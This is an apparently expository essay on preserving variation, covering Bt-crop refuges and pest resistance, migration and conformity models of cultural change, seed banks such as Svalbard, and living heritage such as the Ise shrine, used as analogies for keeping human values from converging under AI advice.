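Entomologists count one pest species' response to one Bt protein in one country as one case. They call resistance practical when more than half of the insects in some population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. There were three cases of practical resistance in 2005. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports 30 among 80 cases, involving 11 pests in seven countries. The latest figure is at least 31, from *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2025).

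The theory predicts fairly well which pests stay susceptible. In the 2017 review, 30 cases had enough data to judge whether the plants killed nearly all insects carrying a single resistance gene. The plants did so in 9 of the 13 cases where the pest had stayed susceptible, and in none of the 17 where resistance had appeared or begun to appear.

Large refuges can make up for a Bt crop that kills too few pests. The first Bt cotton in Australia did not kill enough bollworms with one copy of a resistance gene, so the authorities required refuges of at least 70% from 1996 until a cotton with two Bt proteins replaced it. The bollworm was still susceptible to both proteins when Tabashnik and Carrière wrote their review. In the United States the minimum refuge for the same cotton was 4%, and a closely related species was resistant by 2002. Refuge size may not explain the whole difference, because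 the American species also feeds on Bt maize and Australia grew no Bt crop except cotton. *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea* reports that only one of the Bt proteins American farmers use against this pest still works, and researchers have found early signs of resistance to it.

The pink bollworm allows a better comparison because it attacks cotton in all three of the largest producing countries. In India refuges were scarce, and the pest became resistant to two Bt proteins in less than ten years. American growers planted refuges for the first ten years, then switched to releasing sterile moths, which mate with the rare resistant ones and leave no offspring. They released 11.4 billion in Arizona between 2006 and 2014. The pest never became resistant in the United States, and the government declared it eradicated there in 2018.

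In China resistance rose at first, because nobody required refuges and few farmers had them. From about 2009, growers in the Yangtze valley planted more second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, because it was cheaper. A quarter of these plants made no Bt protein, so the growers had planted a refuge without meaning to, and resistance fell. This is probably the strongest evidence for refuges on record, because the pest and the region stayed the same while the refuge grew. It also suggests that a refuge lasts best when growers profit from keeping it.

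Resistance can appear without much warning after years of successful control. In Canada, Bt maize controlled the European corn borer for more than 20 years before resistance to one protein turned up in Nova Scotia in 2018. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports the first resistance to two more proteins, found in test plots observed between 2019 and 2023, and recommends closer monitoring in regions with little Bt maize.

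### Farmers who planted no refuge

A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of the crop to insects, while the benefit comes years later and goes to every farmer in the region. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the susceptibility of pests as a common resource, like a fishery, which each user has a reason to overuse.

India required refuges, and approved companies supplied the seed for them in a separate bag, but most of the more than seven million growers did not plant it. Planting refuges made their work more complicated, they feared losing money, and sellers of unapproved Bt seed often supplied no refuge seed. Nobody checked whether growers complied. In Brazil refuges were voluntary, and perhaps only 20% of growers followed the recommendations. American seed companies must enforce the rules through contracts and refuse seed to farmers who repeatedly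 break them, but those farmers can still buy from a competitor.

Farmers' own reports aren't a reliable check on whether they plant refuges. CSPI, an American consumer group, used government data from Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska and found that 19% of farms growing Bt maize broke the rule requiring a 20% refuge, many more than the industry's telephone survey had shown. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, reported in its *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* that 96% of 250 surveyed growers in Spain said they complied. That figure includes 50 whose plantings were small enough to be exempt. EFSA's earlier *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* argued that the exemption should not apply where many small plots add up to a large area, because moths move between farms.

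Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) describes research in which farmers, especially in the eastern Corn Belt, planted more rootworm-resistant Bt maize than was good even for their own profits.

People who keep an awkward value alive face the same problem, because people who gave it up also benefit if it turns out to be needed. Carrière and colleagues list remedies for farmers that would partly carry over, such as subsidised refuge seed and refuges that neighbours maintain together. They also note that many people will protect a shared resource as long as they see their peers doing so. Keeping children away from AI advice is much harder for one family alone than for a school where every family has agreed to do it.

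### What exchange does to a separate community

The crop refuge needs mixing, but mixing also erases differences. Population geneticists work out how much with the island model, which Sewall Wright developed in the first half of the twentieth century. Many groups of N individuals each receive migrants from all the others, at a rate m per generation, so that Nm is the number of migrants a group receives. Drift removes the familiar 1/(2N) of a group's diversity in each generation. Migrants undo some of this, because either of two randomly chosen gene copies may have come from outside, with a chance of about 2m. When the two effects balance,

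F_ST = 1/(4Nm + 1),

where F_ST is, as before, the share of variation that lies between groups. One migrant every four generations (Nm = 0.25) gives 0.5, one in every generation gives 0.2, and five give about 0.05.

One migrant per generation has the same effect on a group of any size. A migrant has less influence on a city of a million than on a village of 100, but drift in the city is slower by the same factor.

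The formula describes a balance that may take very many generations to reach. *Using neutral, selected, and hitchhiker loci to assess connectivity of marine populations* lists the formula's other strong assumptions, including constant and equal group sizes, and notes that a low F_ST need not mean strong migration. Groups that separated recently may have a low F_ST because they still share most of what they inherited. *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome* describes a model with a recent split in which populations can keep diverging slowly even with 3.3 migrants per generation.

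A value reserve would start with a difference that history had already produced, so the more useful question is how fast exchange wears it away. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, applies Wright's model to culture. If newcomers make up a share m of a community, and p and p̄ are the shares of people inside and outside who hold a value, the share inside becomes

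p′ = p(1 − m) + p̄m.

Suppose the valley whose people wanted to preserve their duty to take in strangers has 1,000 residents, 90% of whom accept the duty, while 40% of the 100,000 people outside do. If 50 people from each side swap places every generation, acceptance falls to 87.5% in the valley after one generation and rises to 40.025% outside. After ten generations, it is 70% in the valley and 40.2% outside. The exchange changes the valley a hundred times as much as its surroundings because the valley has a hundredth of the population. If nobody moved, both percentages would stay the same.

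A crop refuge avoids this trade-off because its ordinary insects outnumber the resistant ones, by 200,000 to 100 in the worked example. The valley is outnumbered, as the resistant insects were. A small, open reserve of values that relied on movement alone would therefore converge on its surroundings, and a sealed one would influence nobody.

Insects from a crop refuge mate at random with those from the Bt fields, so the resistance gene is equally common on both kinds of land. The refuge therefore preserves susceptibility to Bt throughout a region without preserving a distinct community anywhere. The closest counterpart for values might be occasions in ordinary life, such as lessons in which pupils argue about right and wrong without an AI assistant, or juries that deliberate without one. Most people would take part in them at some point, so the participants would not form a separate group.

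Seed companies have tried something similar by mixing ordinary seed into each bag of Bt seed, at 5–10% in American maize. This ensures that farmers who buy it plant a refuge. However, larvae crawl from plant to plant and get partial doses of the protein, which may help insects with one resistance gene more than those with none. One lesson a week without AI could similarly fail to protect the intended habits if pupils brought in opinions they had taken from an assistant the night before.

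### Where people differ from moths

The island model gives absurd answers when applied to people's values. Mesoudi cites an average F_ST of about 0.08 for answers to the World Values Survey. By the model's formula, countries that differ this much would exchange about three migrants per generation. Actual migration is far higher. In 2015, 13% of Britain's population had been born abroad.

People can change their values after they move, whereas a moth keeps its genes. One study of immigrants to the United States, which Mesoudi reviews, compared four generations on 26 attitudes to matters such as family, religion and government. Between the first and second generations, 13 of the attitudes moved at least halfway towards those of the adopted country, and 23 had done so by the fourth. In Britain, second-generation Bangladeshis had moved about halfway towards their neighbours on collectivism but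 had hardly changed in religiosity. So a community may be open to outside influence on one value and nearly closed to it on another.

Mesoudi attributes the pattern to conformity, people's tendency to adopt the majority's behaviour more often than they would if they copied others at random. In his models, a surprisingly small amount of conformity is enough to keep groups different despite migration.

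Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone in the valley accepts the duty, nobody outside does, and newcomers replace a tenth of the valley's people in each generation. If each young person copies one randomly chosen resident, 35% of residents accept the duty after ten generations. If each looks at three residents and does what most of them do, the share settles at about 93%, because most newcomers' children adopt the majority's view.

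The protection fails once newcomers exceed one in nine, or about 11%. With 12% newcomers, the duty is still at 84% after ten generations and doesn't fall below half until the 26th, but it is at about 2% by the 30th. For a long time, an observer would have trouble telling a safe community from one that was going to lose the value.

Conformity also makes it hard for the duty to spread beyond the valley. If 1% of people outside the valley hold the duty and everyone there adopts the majority view among three people, only about 0.03% hold it in the next generation. Emigrants who scatter would pass it on to hardly anyone. They would pass it on to more people by settling together, since young people could then learn from several of them. Mesoudi calls the tendency to mix with similar people assortation, and it slows migrants' adoption of local ways.

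People also copy whoever seems to be doing well, which is bad for a value that disadvantages its holders. In Mesoudi's second model, copying successful people preserved cooperation only where strong institutions punished those who did not cooperate. Hospitality could survive such copying in the valley if neighbours shunned anyone who turned a stranger away, but emigrants would no longer face that pressure.

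Persuasion makes a group's influence less dependent on its size. The Quakers did not need to marry or outnumber other Britons to turn them against the slave trade, and Mau Piailug restored a skill to Hawaiʻi by teaching a few people. Unlike a moth, which can pass its genes only to its own offspring, a teacher or writer can reach people who have never met anyone from the valley.

Outsiders can reach the valley in the same way. A community could refuse every newcomer and still let its children ask an AI assistant for moral advice. The share of influence from outside would then be well above zero, and conformity would protect the community less because every child's sample would include the same assistant. Suppose each child learns from two neighbours and an assistant that never recommends the duty, and again does what most of the three do. The child accepts the duty only if both neighbours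 hold it, so if a share p of one generation accepts it, p² of the next will. Acceptance would fall from 99% to 72% after five generations and 8% after eight, even with no newcomers.

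## What seed banks keep and lose

Children in an isolated valley can still lose its duty of hospitality, because they keep learning from whatever reaches them. A seed bank avoids this kind of change by almost stopping the seeds' biological activity. Dry, frozen seeds don't breed, compete or adapt, so even complete change in the fields around the bank doesn't alter them. But they still age, so staff must sow them before they die and harvest a new generation, which may differ from the old one.

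### From the field to the freezer

Most samples begin as a few hundred or a few thousand seeds from a field, a market stall or a farmer's store. The collector records the place and date and, if anyone is there to ask, what the growers call the plant and how they use it. At the bank, technicians clean the seeds and dry them in cool, dry air, since heat would damage them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends 5–20 °C and 10–25% relative humidity in its 2014 standards. Technicians then seal the seeds in airtight packets and freeze them at about −18 °C.

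Seed banks also put some of the seeds on damp paper and count how many sprout. For most crops, FAO wants more than 85% to germinate at the start, and it asks banks to repeat the test at intervals. When germination falls below 85% of its starting level, or too few seeds remain for three sowings, the bank has to regenerate the sample by growing some of the seed and harvesting a fresh supply. A sample that began at 96% needs regeneration once it drops below about 82%.

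Many banks divide each sample in two. They keep one part frozen and seldom touch it, and they refrigerate the other and send small packets from it to breeders, researchers and farmers. Each request uses up seed, so banks have to regenerate the samples that people want most more often than the rest.

### From Leningrad to Svalbard

The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov built the first worldwide seed collection. Between 1916 and 1940 he gathered crop seed on five continents, and he noticed that most varieties of each crop grew in a few regions, many of them mountainous, such as Ethiopia and the Andes. He thought farmers had first domesticated the crops there. He wanted the seed as raw material for breeding hardier crops for the Soviet Union. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, attacked him for years, and in August 1940 the secret police arrested Vavilov on a collecting trip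 in western Ukraine. He died in prison in 1943.

When the German army surrounded Leningrad in 1941, Vavilov's institute there held around 250,000 samples, by historians' usual estimate. The staff guarded rice, maize and peanuts from rats and from starving people, though they were starving too. At least nine of them died, most of hunger, and some accounts give a much higher number. The institute had no freezers, so the survivors also had to keep sowing the seeds to keep the collection alive.

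Long-term cold storage spread after the Second World War. The United States opened a national seed laboratory at Fort Collins, Colorado, in 1958. Governments took more interest after 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. At the time, most of the country's hybrid maize carried the same inherited trait, which saved seed companies a costly step in production but also made the plants susceptible to the fungus.

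The Nordic countries' gene bank, now called NordGen, began keeping a backup of its seed on Svalbard in 1984, according to NordGen's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. This gave Norway the idea for the much larger vault it opened in 2008. Machines cool the vault's rooms to −18 °C, well below the temperature of the frozen ground.

The Svalbard vault sends nothing to breeders or farmers. A gene bank using it must already have placed a duplicate in a second gene bank, as CGIAR explains, and must make its own seed available for research, breeding and education. The seeds still belong to the bank that sent them, and nobody else may open its boxes or take anything out, according to NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit*. The vault's staff therefore can't test whether the seeds are alive, and each depositor has to judge from the copies it kept.

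The vault held 1,378,238 samples from 131 gene banks at the end of 2025 (NordGen, *Annual Progress Report 2025*) and 1,401,285 samples in June 2026 (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone*, 2026). In October another 21 gene banks sent more than 16,000 samples (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026), which should bring the total to about 1,417,000.

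The building's one scare came in October 2016, when warm, rainy weather sent water into the entrance tunnel. The water froze well short of the seeds, and Norway later rebuilt the tunnel. Smaller problems are more typical. A 2023 check found that 12 samples on NordGen's list had never been in its boxes. In 2025 a box from a gene bank in India broke on the way and lost four samples, which the gene bank will replace from its own stock.

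### One withdrawal and a wartime deposit

Almost every sample that has ever left the vault belonged to ICARDA, which lost its gene bank in Syria in the civil war. ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,057 in 2019, a total of 116,484. NordGen lists only ten other samples that gene banks took back for use, three of barley and seven of rye, all of which the depositors needed to regenerate.

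ICARDA's withdrawals took four years because a gene bank can grow only a limited number of samples each season and has to keep them from mixing. The staff grew the seed in Lebanon and Morocco, put part of the harvest into their new gene banks, and in 2017 began sending fresh copies back to Svalbard. In June 2026 they sent another 1,172 samples there, including chickpeas, lentils and cereals.

This is the only time anyone has tested the whole system, and it worked. But it tested rescue from a sudden disaster and gives little evidence about very long storage, since none of the seed had been in the vault for more than 11 years. The rescue also depended on ICARDA's staff, who had time to ship samples before they lost the building. Enough of them kept working elsewhere to know what to do with the seed when it came back.

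The war damaged Ukraine's gene bank buildings in Kharkiv in 2022. According to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, Ukrainian scientists and their foreign partners used European Union money to move 51,000 samples to the west of the country, and opened a permanent backup centre at the end of 2025. The samples they moved make up about a third of the national collection of more than 154,300. On 13 October 2026 Ukraine sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its first deposit there since the full-scale invasion. *Україна вперше від початку війни передала насіння до сховища за Полярним колом*, on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, lists 200 samples of triticale (a cross between wheat and rye), 200 of millet, 162 of barley and 100 of buckwheat among them. Glavcom also reports that the original plan was to send more than a thousand.

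Interfax-Ukraine also reports that about 10% of the national collection has now been transferred. The 773 samples are only 0.5% of it, so the 10% figure must include other transfers or be a mistake. Most of the collection still has no copy in Svalbard. Sudan's gene bank, which is in a similar position, has been rebuilding its collection during a civil war and sent 982 samples in June 2026 with help from an emergency fund.

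### How stored seed ages

Seeds die in storage even when nothing goes wrong. Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts, of the University of Reading, published the standard formula for predicting this in 1980. They assumed that the lifespans of the seeds in a sample follow a bell curve, so that a few die early, most die around the middle and a few last much longer. Viability, the share of seeds still able to germinate, then falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Their equation is

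v = Kᵢ − p/σ.

A sample's viability, v, is its starting viability, Kᵢ, minus p/σ, where p is the time in storage and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the seeds' lifespans. Both v and Kᵢ are in probits, units that turn the survival curve into a straight line. A value of 2 probits means that 97.7% of the seeds are alive, 1 means 84.1%, 0 means 50%, and −1 means 15.9%.

If σ is 50 years, a sample loses one probit every 50 years:

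| Years in store | Sample that starts at 97.7% | Sample that starts at 84.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 50 | 84.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 150 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The first sample reaches FAO's threshold for regeneration after about 52 years and the second after only 22, although both are stored under the same conditions. The difference arises before storage, for instance if somebody harvests the seed too early or leaves it damp in a sack for a month. A bank can't make up for that by keeping the seed colder.

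Moisture and temperature determine σ:

log₁₀σ = K_E − C_W log₁₀m − C_H t − C_Q t²,

where m is the seed's moisture content as a percentage of its weight, t is the temperature in °C, and the other four terms are constants that researchers estimate for each species. With the constants that Ellis and Roberts gave for barley, drying the seed from 10% moisture to 5% makes σ about 60 times as long, and cooling it from 20 °C to −18 °C makes it about 36 times as long. Drying therefore matters at least as much as freezing, though past a certain point further drying brings no benefit.

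The equation predicts that well-dried barley seed will live for thousands of years at −18 °C, but nobody has observed this. Researchers estimate the constants from seed kept warm and damp, which dies within months, and then extrapolate to conditions in which seed hardly ages. Records from real freezers cover less time but are more reliable. In 2005 Christina Walters and colleagues examined about 42,000 samples of 276 species in the American national collection and found that seeds of the carrot and cabbage families usually died early, while those of the mallow family, which includes cotton, lasted well. FAO therefore wants banks to retest each sample after a third of the time in which they expect it to reach the threshold, and at least every 40 years.

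NordGen has placed seeds of several major crops at Svalbard for a 100-year germination study, adding the last of them in 2025. In its annual report, NordGen warns that parts of the main collection there are getting old and that depositors will have to replace them. Many of the smaller gene banks needed outside money to send their seed, so they will probably need it again.

### What changes when a bank regrows its seed

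A variety can change during a century in a seed bank, for two reasons. Some frozen seeds die before others, and the survivors are not always a representative sample. The bank then grows a new generation from a limited number of plants, usually in a place where the variety never grew before.

A sample might contain equal numbers of two types of seed, both starting at 97.7% viability, with a σ of 100 years for the first type and 25 for the second. After 36 years, the sample's overall viability falls to FAO's threshold, and the longer-lived type makes up 57% of the living seeds. If the bank waits 75 years, until nearly half of all the seeds are dead, the longer-lived type makes up 85%. Seeds with 53% germination would be plenty for growing a new crop, so much of the point of regenerating early is to prevent this shift in the mix.

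Regeneration also causes genetic drift. By the formula for small populations, a bank that grows 50 plants every 25 years keeps 90% of a sample's gene diversity after 250 years (0.99¹⁰). A farmer who saves seed from 1,000 plants every year keeps 88% over the same period (0.9995²⁵⁰), because the farmer's seed goes through 250 generations and the bank's through ten. So freezing slows drift mainly by reducing the number of generations. A popular sample that runs out every five years goes through 50 generations in that time and keeps about 60%.

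Gene bank samples show such losses. In 2000 Heiko Parzies and colleagues compared barley from Syria and Jordan that banks had held for different lengths of time, up to about 70 years. The samples were landraces, traditional varieties that farmers select and save themselves. The longer a bank had held a landrace, the less diversity it contained, and the researchers attributed this to genetic drift during regeneration.

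How well a seed bank preserves genetic diversity depends heavily on how the plant breeds. At the German gene bank in Gatersleben, Andreas Börner and colleagues compared old seed with the latest harvest of the same samples. Wheat, which mostly pollinates itself, had changed very little after as many as 24 regenerations, and only one of the eight samples showed drift. In rye, which depends on pollen from other plants, nearly half of the gene variants in the original samples were missing from the latest harvest. The new seed also contained some variants that the researchers had not found in the old. These could have come from stray pollen, or the researchers could have missed them in the old seed because they were able to test only a small number of old plants.

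The third source of change is selection in the bank's own fields. If the bank grows desert maize in a mild, wet place, plants that do well there leave more seed, whether or not they would do well in the desert. In 1995 Daniela Soleri and Steven Smith grew two varieties of maize from Hopi farmers in Arizona beside seed of the same varieties from a gene bank. The plants differed in several traits, and the researchers suspected that the bank's seed had changed through drift and selection in new surroundings. But Hopi farmers had also kept choosing seed every year so, as with the valley and the world outside it, the differences between the two populations don't show how much each has changed.

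### Plants that a freezer would kill

In 1973 Roberts distinguished "orthodox" seeds, which survive drying and to which the viability equation applies, from "recalcitrant" seeds, which die if they dry out. Recalcitrant seeds include acorns and the seeds of cacao, mango and rubber. They can't be frozen moist either, because ice crystals destroy their cells. In 2017 Sarah Wyse and John Dickie estimated that about 8% of the world's seed plants have recalcitrant seeds, and about 18% of those in tropical and subtropical moist forests. The ordinary method of drying and freezing seeds therefore works worst in the places with the most plant species.

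CGIAR says that banks cannot rely on long-term seed storage for banana, potato, sweet potato, cassava and yam, which are five of the ten most important crops. Growers propagate these crops from tubers, cuttings or shoots. Their seeds aren't necessarily recalcitrant, and potato seed stores well, but a potato seedling is a new individual that may taste and yield quite differently from its parent. Freezing potato seed therefore keeps the genes of potatoes in general but loses the particular variety.

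Conservationists therefore keep such plants growing, in orchards, fields or glass tubes. These living collections need constant work and are easy to lose. As the German army approached Leningrad, members of Vavilov's institute worked under fire to dig up the potato collection at its Pavlovsk station, outside the city. That winter they burned whatever they could find to keep the tubers from freezing. In 2010 the station nearly lost the land where its fruit and berry plants grow to a housing development.

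Another option is to cut out the tiny growing tip of a shoot, treat it with a protective solution and store it in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The tip can later grow into a whole plant of the same variety. The International Potato Center has opened a vault in Lima for frozen copies of these crops from Latin American countries. The method requires skilled work on every variety, and a protocol that works for one may kill another.

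### Growing ancestors beside their descendants

Stored seeds stay alive without evolving, so they can also be used to measure evolution. In a resurrection experiment, researchers germinate seed from an old population and grow it beside descendants collected from the same place years later. Because both groups have the same soil, water and light, any consistent difference between them should be inherited.

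Steven Franks, Sheina Sim and Arthur Weis did this in 2007 with field mustard, an annual plant, from two sites in southern California. They had seed from 1997, before a drought that lasted several years, and from 2004, at the end of it. They predicted that the drought had favoured plants that flowered early and set seed before the soil dried out. The descendants did flower earlier, by 1.9 days at one site and 8.6 days at the other. Crosses between ancestors and descendants flowered at times in between, as one would expect if the difference was genetic. The researchers also checked that drought favoured early flowering strongly enough to explain the change, which took about seven generations.

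The design compares the descendants only with ancestors whose seed survived storage. If late-flowering plants had shorter-lived seed, the recovered ancestors would flower earlier on average than the original population did, and the experiment would underestimate the change. Researchers can't grow the dead seeds to check for this bias, but they can reduce it by storing the seed well from the start and by growing both groups for one generation before comparing them, which also evens out the effects of seed age on the seedlings.

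Franks helped found Project Baseline, which stores seed for future comparisons of this kind. By 2016 its collectors had stored seed from 831 populations of 61 wild species in the United States, most of them on land that is likely to stay undeveloped. They kept the seed of each mother plant separate, about 78,000 plants, so that later users can see whether some families have died out in storage. Researchers will withdraw portions over about 50 years.

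If Franks and colleagues had kept only a record of flowering dates from 1997, they could not have told whether the plants had changed or only the weather. The 2030 opinion surveys in the invented valley would be a similarly weak baseline, because no one could later ask the respondents new questions.

### Banks and farms

Biologists distinguish *ex situ* conservation, which keeps samples in a bank, from *in situ* conservation, which keeps a population where it lives and evolves. For crops, *in situ* conservation means that farmers go on growing their own varieties. Specialists have argued over the two approaches since the 1960s, when FAO was planning its first international efforts. Otto Frankel, who later proposed core collections, thought that modern varieties were replacing landraces too quickly to rely on farmers, and that nobody could fairly ask farmers to stay poor so that breeders could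 have their seed. Erna Bennett, a plant collector who worked for FAO, replied that conservation should let crops continue evolving and that their current state deserved no special protection, but most of the funding went to *ex situ* conservation.

Later critics have developed her objection. In 2009 the philosopher Thom van Dooren argued that banking treats a variety as a set of genes for breeders to use later, and separates it from the growers whose work produced its diversity and keeps producing it. Storing the variety can then make its disappearance from the fields seem acceptable. The historian Helen Anne Curry argues in *Endangered Maize* (2022) that scientists who collected maize in the twentieth century often assumed farmers' varieties would soon vanish, so they focused on storage and gave little thought to helping farmers keep growing them.

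In Mexico the maize varieties survived. Mauricio Bellon and colleagues estimated in 2018 that small farmers there plant about 138 billion genetically different maize plants in a single season. The Svalbard vault, at roughly 500 seeds per sample, holds about 700 million seeds across all crops. Rare mutations are much more likely to turn up among the farmers' plants, and drought and disease test those plants every year.

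When the vault opened in 2008, GRAIN, which campaigns for small farmers, complained that it served institutions and gave farmers no direct claim on varieties their families had developed. NordGen's figures largely support this complaint. By the end of 2025, international centres had deposited 55% of the samples in the vault, national gene banks and universities 40%, and non-governmental organizations 0.8%. Some communities have deposited their own seed, such as the Cherokee Nation, which sent seed of nine traditional crops in 2020. CGIAR says its banks are meant to complement farmers' seed saving and often help communities recover varieties they have lost.

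Experiments give both sides some support, because evolution on farms sometimes keeps a variety suited to current conditions and sometimes loses traits that a frozen sample retains. Yves Vigouroux and colleagues grew pearl millet collected in villages across Niger in 1976 and millet collected from the same villages in 2003. The later millet matured sooner, and a gene variant for early flowering had become more common than chance would explain. The farmers' own varieties had adapted to decades of drought. In 2012 Helen Jensen and colleagues tested Moroccan barley against powdery mildew, a fungus that evolves along with its host. In some places, barley that had stayed in farmers' fields was more resistant than local seed that had spent years in a bank, and in others it was less resistant.

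The best reply to the critics is that farms and banks fail in different ways. A farmer may drop a variety because buyers want another, or because the children have moved to the city, but neither affects seed in a freezer. A bank may lose its power, funding or seed labels while farmers keep planting their varieties. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies prepared to bring back bean varieties that they assumed had been lost. Louise Sperling's surveys showed that farmers still had most of them, and that the bigger problem was that many families could not afford seed.

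Suppose that over 50 years a variety has a 20% chance of disappearing from farms and a 10% chance of dying in its gene bank. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing it from both is 2%. A 5% chance of a war that destroys the farms and the bank together raises this to almost 7% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069). Most of that risk comes from the war. Keeping a copy in another country would remove nearly all of the war risk, while a second local bank would do little to reduce it.

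Even so, the bank keeps something close to the variety as the collector found it, while the farm keeps a population that has the same name and history but may by now mature earlier, grow shorter or be more resistant. Knowledge of how to use a plant also tends to survive only on the farm. CGIAR cites a remark by Cary Fowler, one of the vault's founders, that gene banks are living libraries without a complete card catalogue. NordGen now attaches strips of film with each sample's data to the boxes in Svalbard, but a typical record covers little more than species, origin and date. Hopi farmers plant their maize as much as 30 centimetres deep, where the sand holds moisture, and Hopi cooks bake a paper-thin bread from the blue kind on a hot stone. A family that asked a gene bank for its great-grandparents' maize could get the seed back but would still need someone to teach them how to plant it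 and bake with it.

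## Living heritage and revived languages

A Hopi family can learn to plant and bake from relatives who never stopped doing it. Many other customs are running out of such teachers, and governments now support the teachers as well as recording what they know. Much of this work goes through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which first protected buildings and only slowly turned to practices.

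### From buildings to practices

The World Heritage Convention, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 1972, covers monuments, groups of buildings, sites and natural places. From 1977 a cultural site could join the World Heritage List only if its design, materials, workmanship and setting were authentic. This test worked fairly well for stone cathedrals but was awkward for Japan, where carpenters regularly take old wooden temples apart, replace the rotten timbers and put the buildings back together. Japan joined the treaty in 1992, and two years later its government invited 45 experts to Nara to reconsider the test.

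*The NARA document on authenticity* (1994), published by ICOMOS, an association of conservation professionals that advises UNESCO, keeps authenticity as a test for heritage sites but gives up fixed criteria for it. Sites are to be judged by the standards of the culture they belong to, and techniques, use and even "spirit and feeling" can count as evidence alongside the original material. The document also calls for everyone to recognise the legitimacy of all parties' values where cultural values seem to conflict. This is a modest request when applied to buildings, but a very strong demand when applied to values in general, since it would cover slaveholders' values as well as those of abolitionist Quakers.

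Customs and skills had a weaker position. Smeets (2025), a former secretary of UNESCO's 2003 Convention, describes how this changed in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention*. In 1989 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on folklore, in which "safeguarding" mainly meant documenting, archiving and protecting the interests of researchers. A 1999 conference in Washington criticised this approach and gave the main role to the people who carry on a tradition. At a 2001 meeting in Turin, the Mexican anthropologist Lourdes Arizpe argued that such heritage is a process of creation, and the other participants broadly agreed.

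The Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage followed in 2003. Intangible heritage means practices, knowledge and skills that people pass from one generation to the next. The convention's definition, reproduced in the commentary *Convention of the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, 2003*, describes this heritage as "constantly recreated" by communities in response to their surroundings and history. Safeguarding now meant keeping this heritage viable, and the measures quoted by Global InCH, a heritage website, include teaching and revival as well as documentation.

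The treaty's purpose was similar to that of a value reserve. *Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage* (Kurin, 2007) describes it as meant to keep living heritage going while globalisation seemed to be making cultures more alike. Alivizatou (2023) calls the mood behind it "safeguarding anxiety".

An early draft of the treaty excluded practices that violated human rights principles from its definition of intangible heritage. Under the final text, they can count as heritage, but the treaty gives them no support. It also requires mutual respect among communities, which should rule out support for a custom built on contempt for the neighbours. This resembles the distinction between keeping a record of a harmful value and keeping a community that practises it.

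Languages were nearly dropped from the treaty. Japan and Turkey strongly opposed mentioning them, and Smeets suspects that UNESCO gave way to governments that disliked the linguistic diversity within their own borders. In practice the treaty protects languages only indirectly, through the customs that depend on them. A reserve for human values that needs governments' approval will probably leave out values that those governments find inconvenient.

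### A shrine that is always new

People at Ise, Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine, preserve the skill of building rather than the buildings themselves. Every 20 years, craftsmen rebuild all 125 shrine buildings and remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects. Priests then move the deity into her new home. The earliest documented rebuilding was in 690, according to the Associated Press, in *Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years*. The 63rd is under way and should end in 2033, after nine years of work costing about $390 million. Tokyo Weekender reports that the largest old pillars become gates and that smaller shrines use other pieces of the old timber for their own repairs.

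Local tourism material, such as *The Shikinen Sengu, the largest festival of Ise Grand Shrine*, explains the 20-year rebuilding cycle as a way of passing on building techniques and rites, though that may be a later explanation. The Associated Press mentions other theories, for instance that the cycle matches how long stored rice keeps. Whatever its origin, the interval suits teaching, because a carpenter can help at 20, do the skilled work at 40 and supervise at 60.

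Builders put up each new shrine on a plot next to the old one, so they can copy a standing example. But errors can build up when each copy is made from the previous one. If each rebuilding changed the height of a pillar by a millimetre at random, up or down, the changes would partly cancel, and after 62 rebuildings the pillar would typically be about 8 millimetres out (√62 ≈ 7.9). If each generation made it a millimetre taller because tall pillars looked grander, it would be 62 millimetres out. Written measurements limit both kinds of error, and Ise has had a description of its buildings since 804. The shrine therefore has both a living practice and a dated record, which is what the invented valley needed.

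Wood Central's *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees* (2026) repeats the popular claim that the shrine's rebuilding cycle has never stopped. The art historian Yukio Lippit told the Associated Press that it stopped twice, during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and after the Second World War. An unbroken cycle would have reached its 68th rebuilding by 2033. The inner shrine was not rebuilt between 1462 and 1585, a gap far longer than any carpenter's working life, so the builders of 1585 must have relied on documents and on what craftsmen had learned from other buildings.

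Lippit also points out that many other shrines once rebuilt regularly but have stopped. Ise still has permanent carpenters' workshops, forests planted for future rebuildings and about seven million pilgrims a year. Few communities that want to preserve a value could count on similar resources.

The builders at Ise still rebuild the shrine for the original reason. A Shinto priest whose family makes models of the shrine told the Associated Press that people want the deity to move into a beautiful new home. If they rebuilt it only to train carpenters, the buildings could be identical even though the reverence was gone.

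### What listing does to a practice

In 2004 the performance scholar Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett raised a similar worry about UNESCO, arguing that putting a custom on an international list changes how people relate to it. Its practitioners start to see it as heritage, officials start to manage it, and outsiders gain a claim on it in the name of humanity. A custom that has lost its use may then get a second life as a display of itself. She also saw safeguarding as a dilemma, because truly living practices don't need it and it won't save those that are almost dead.

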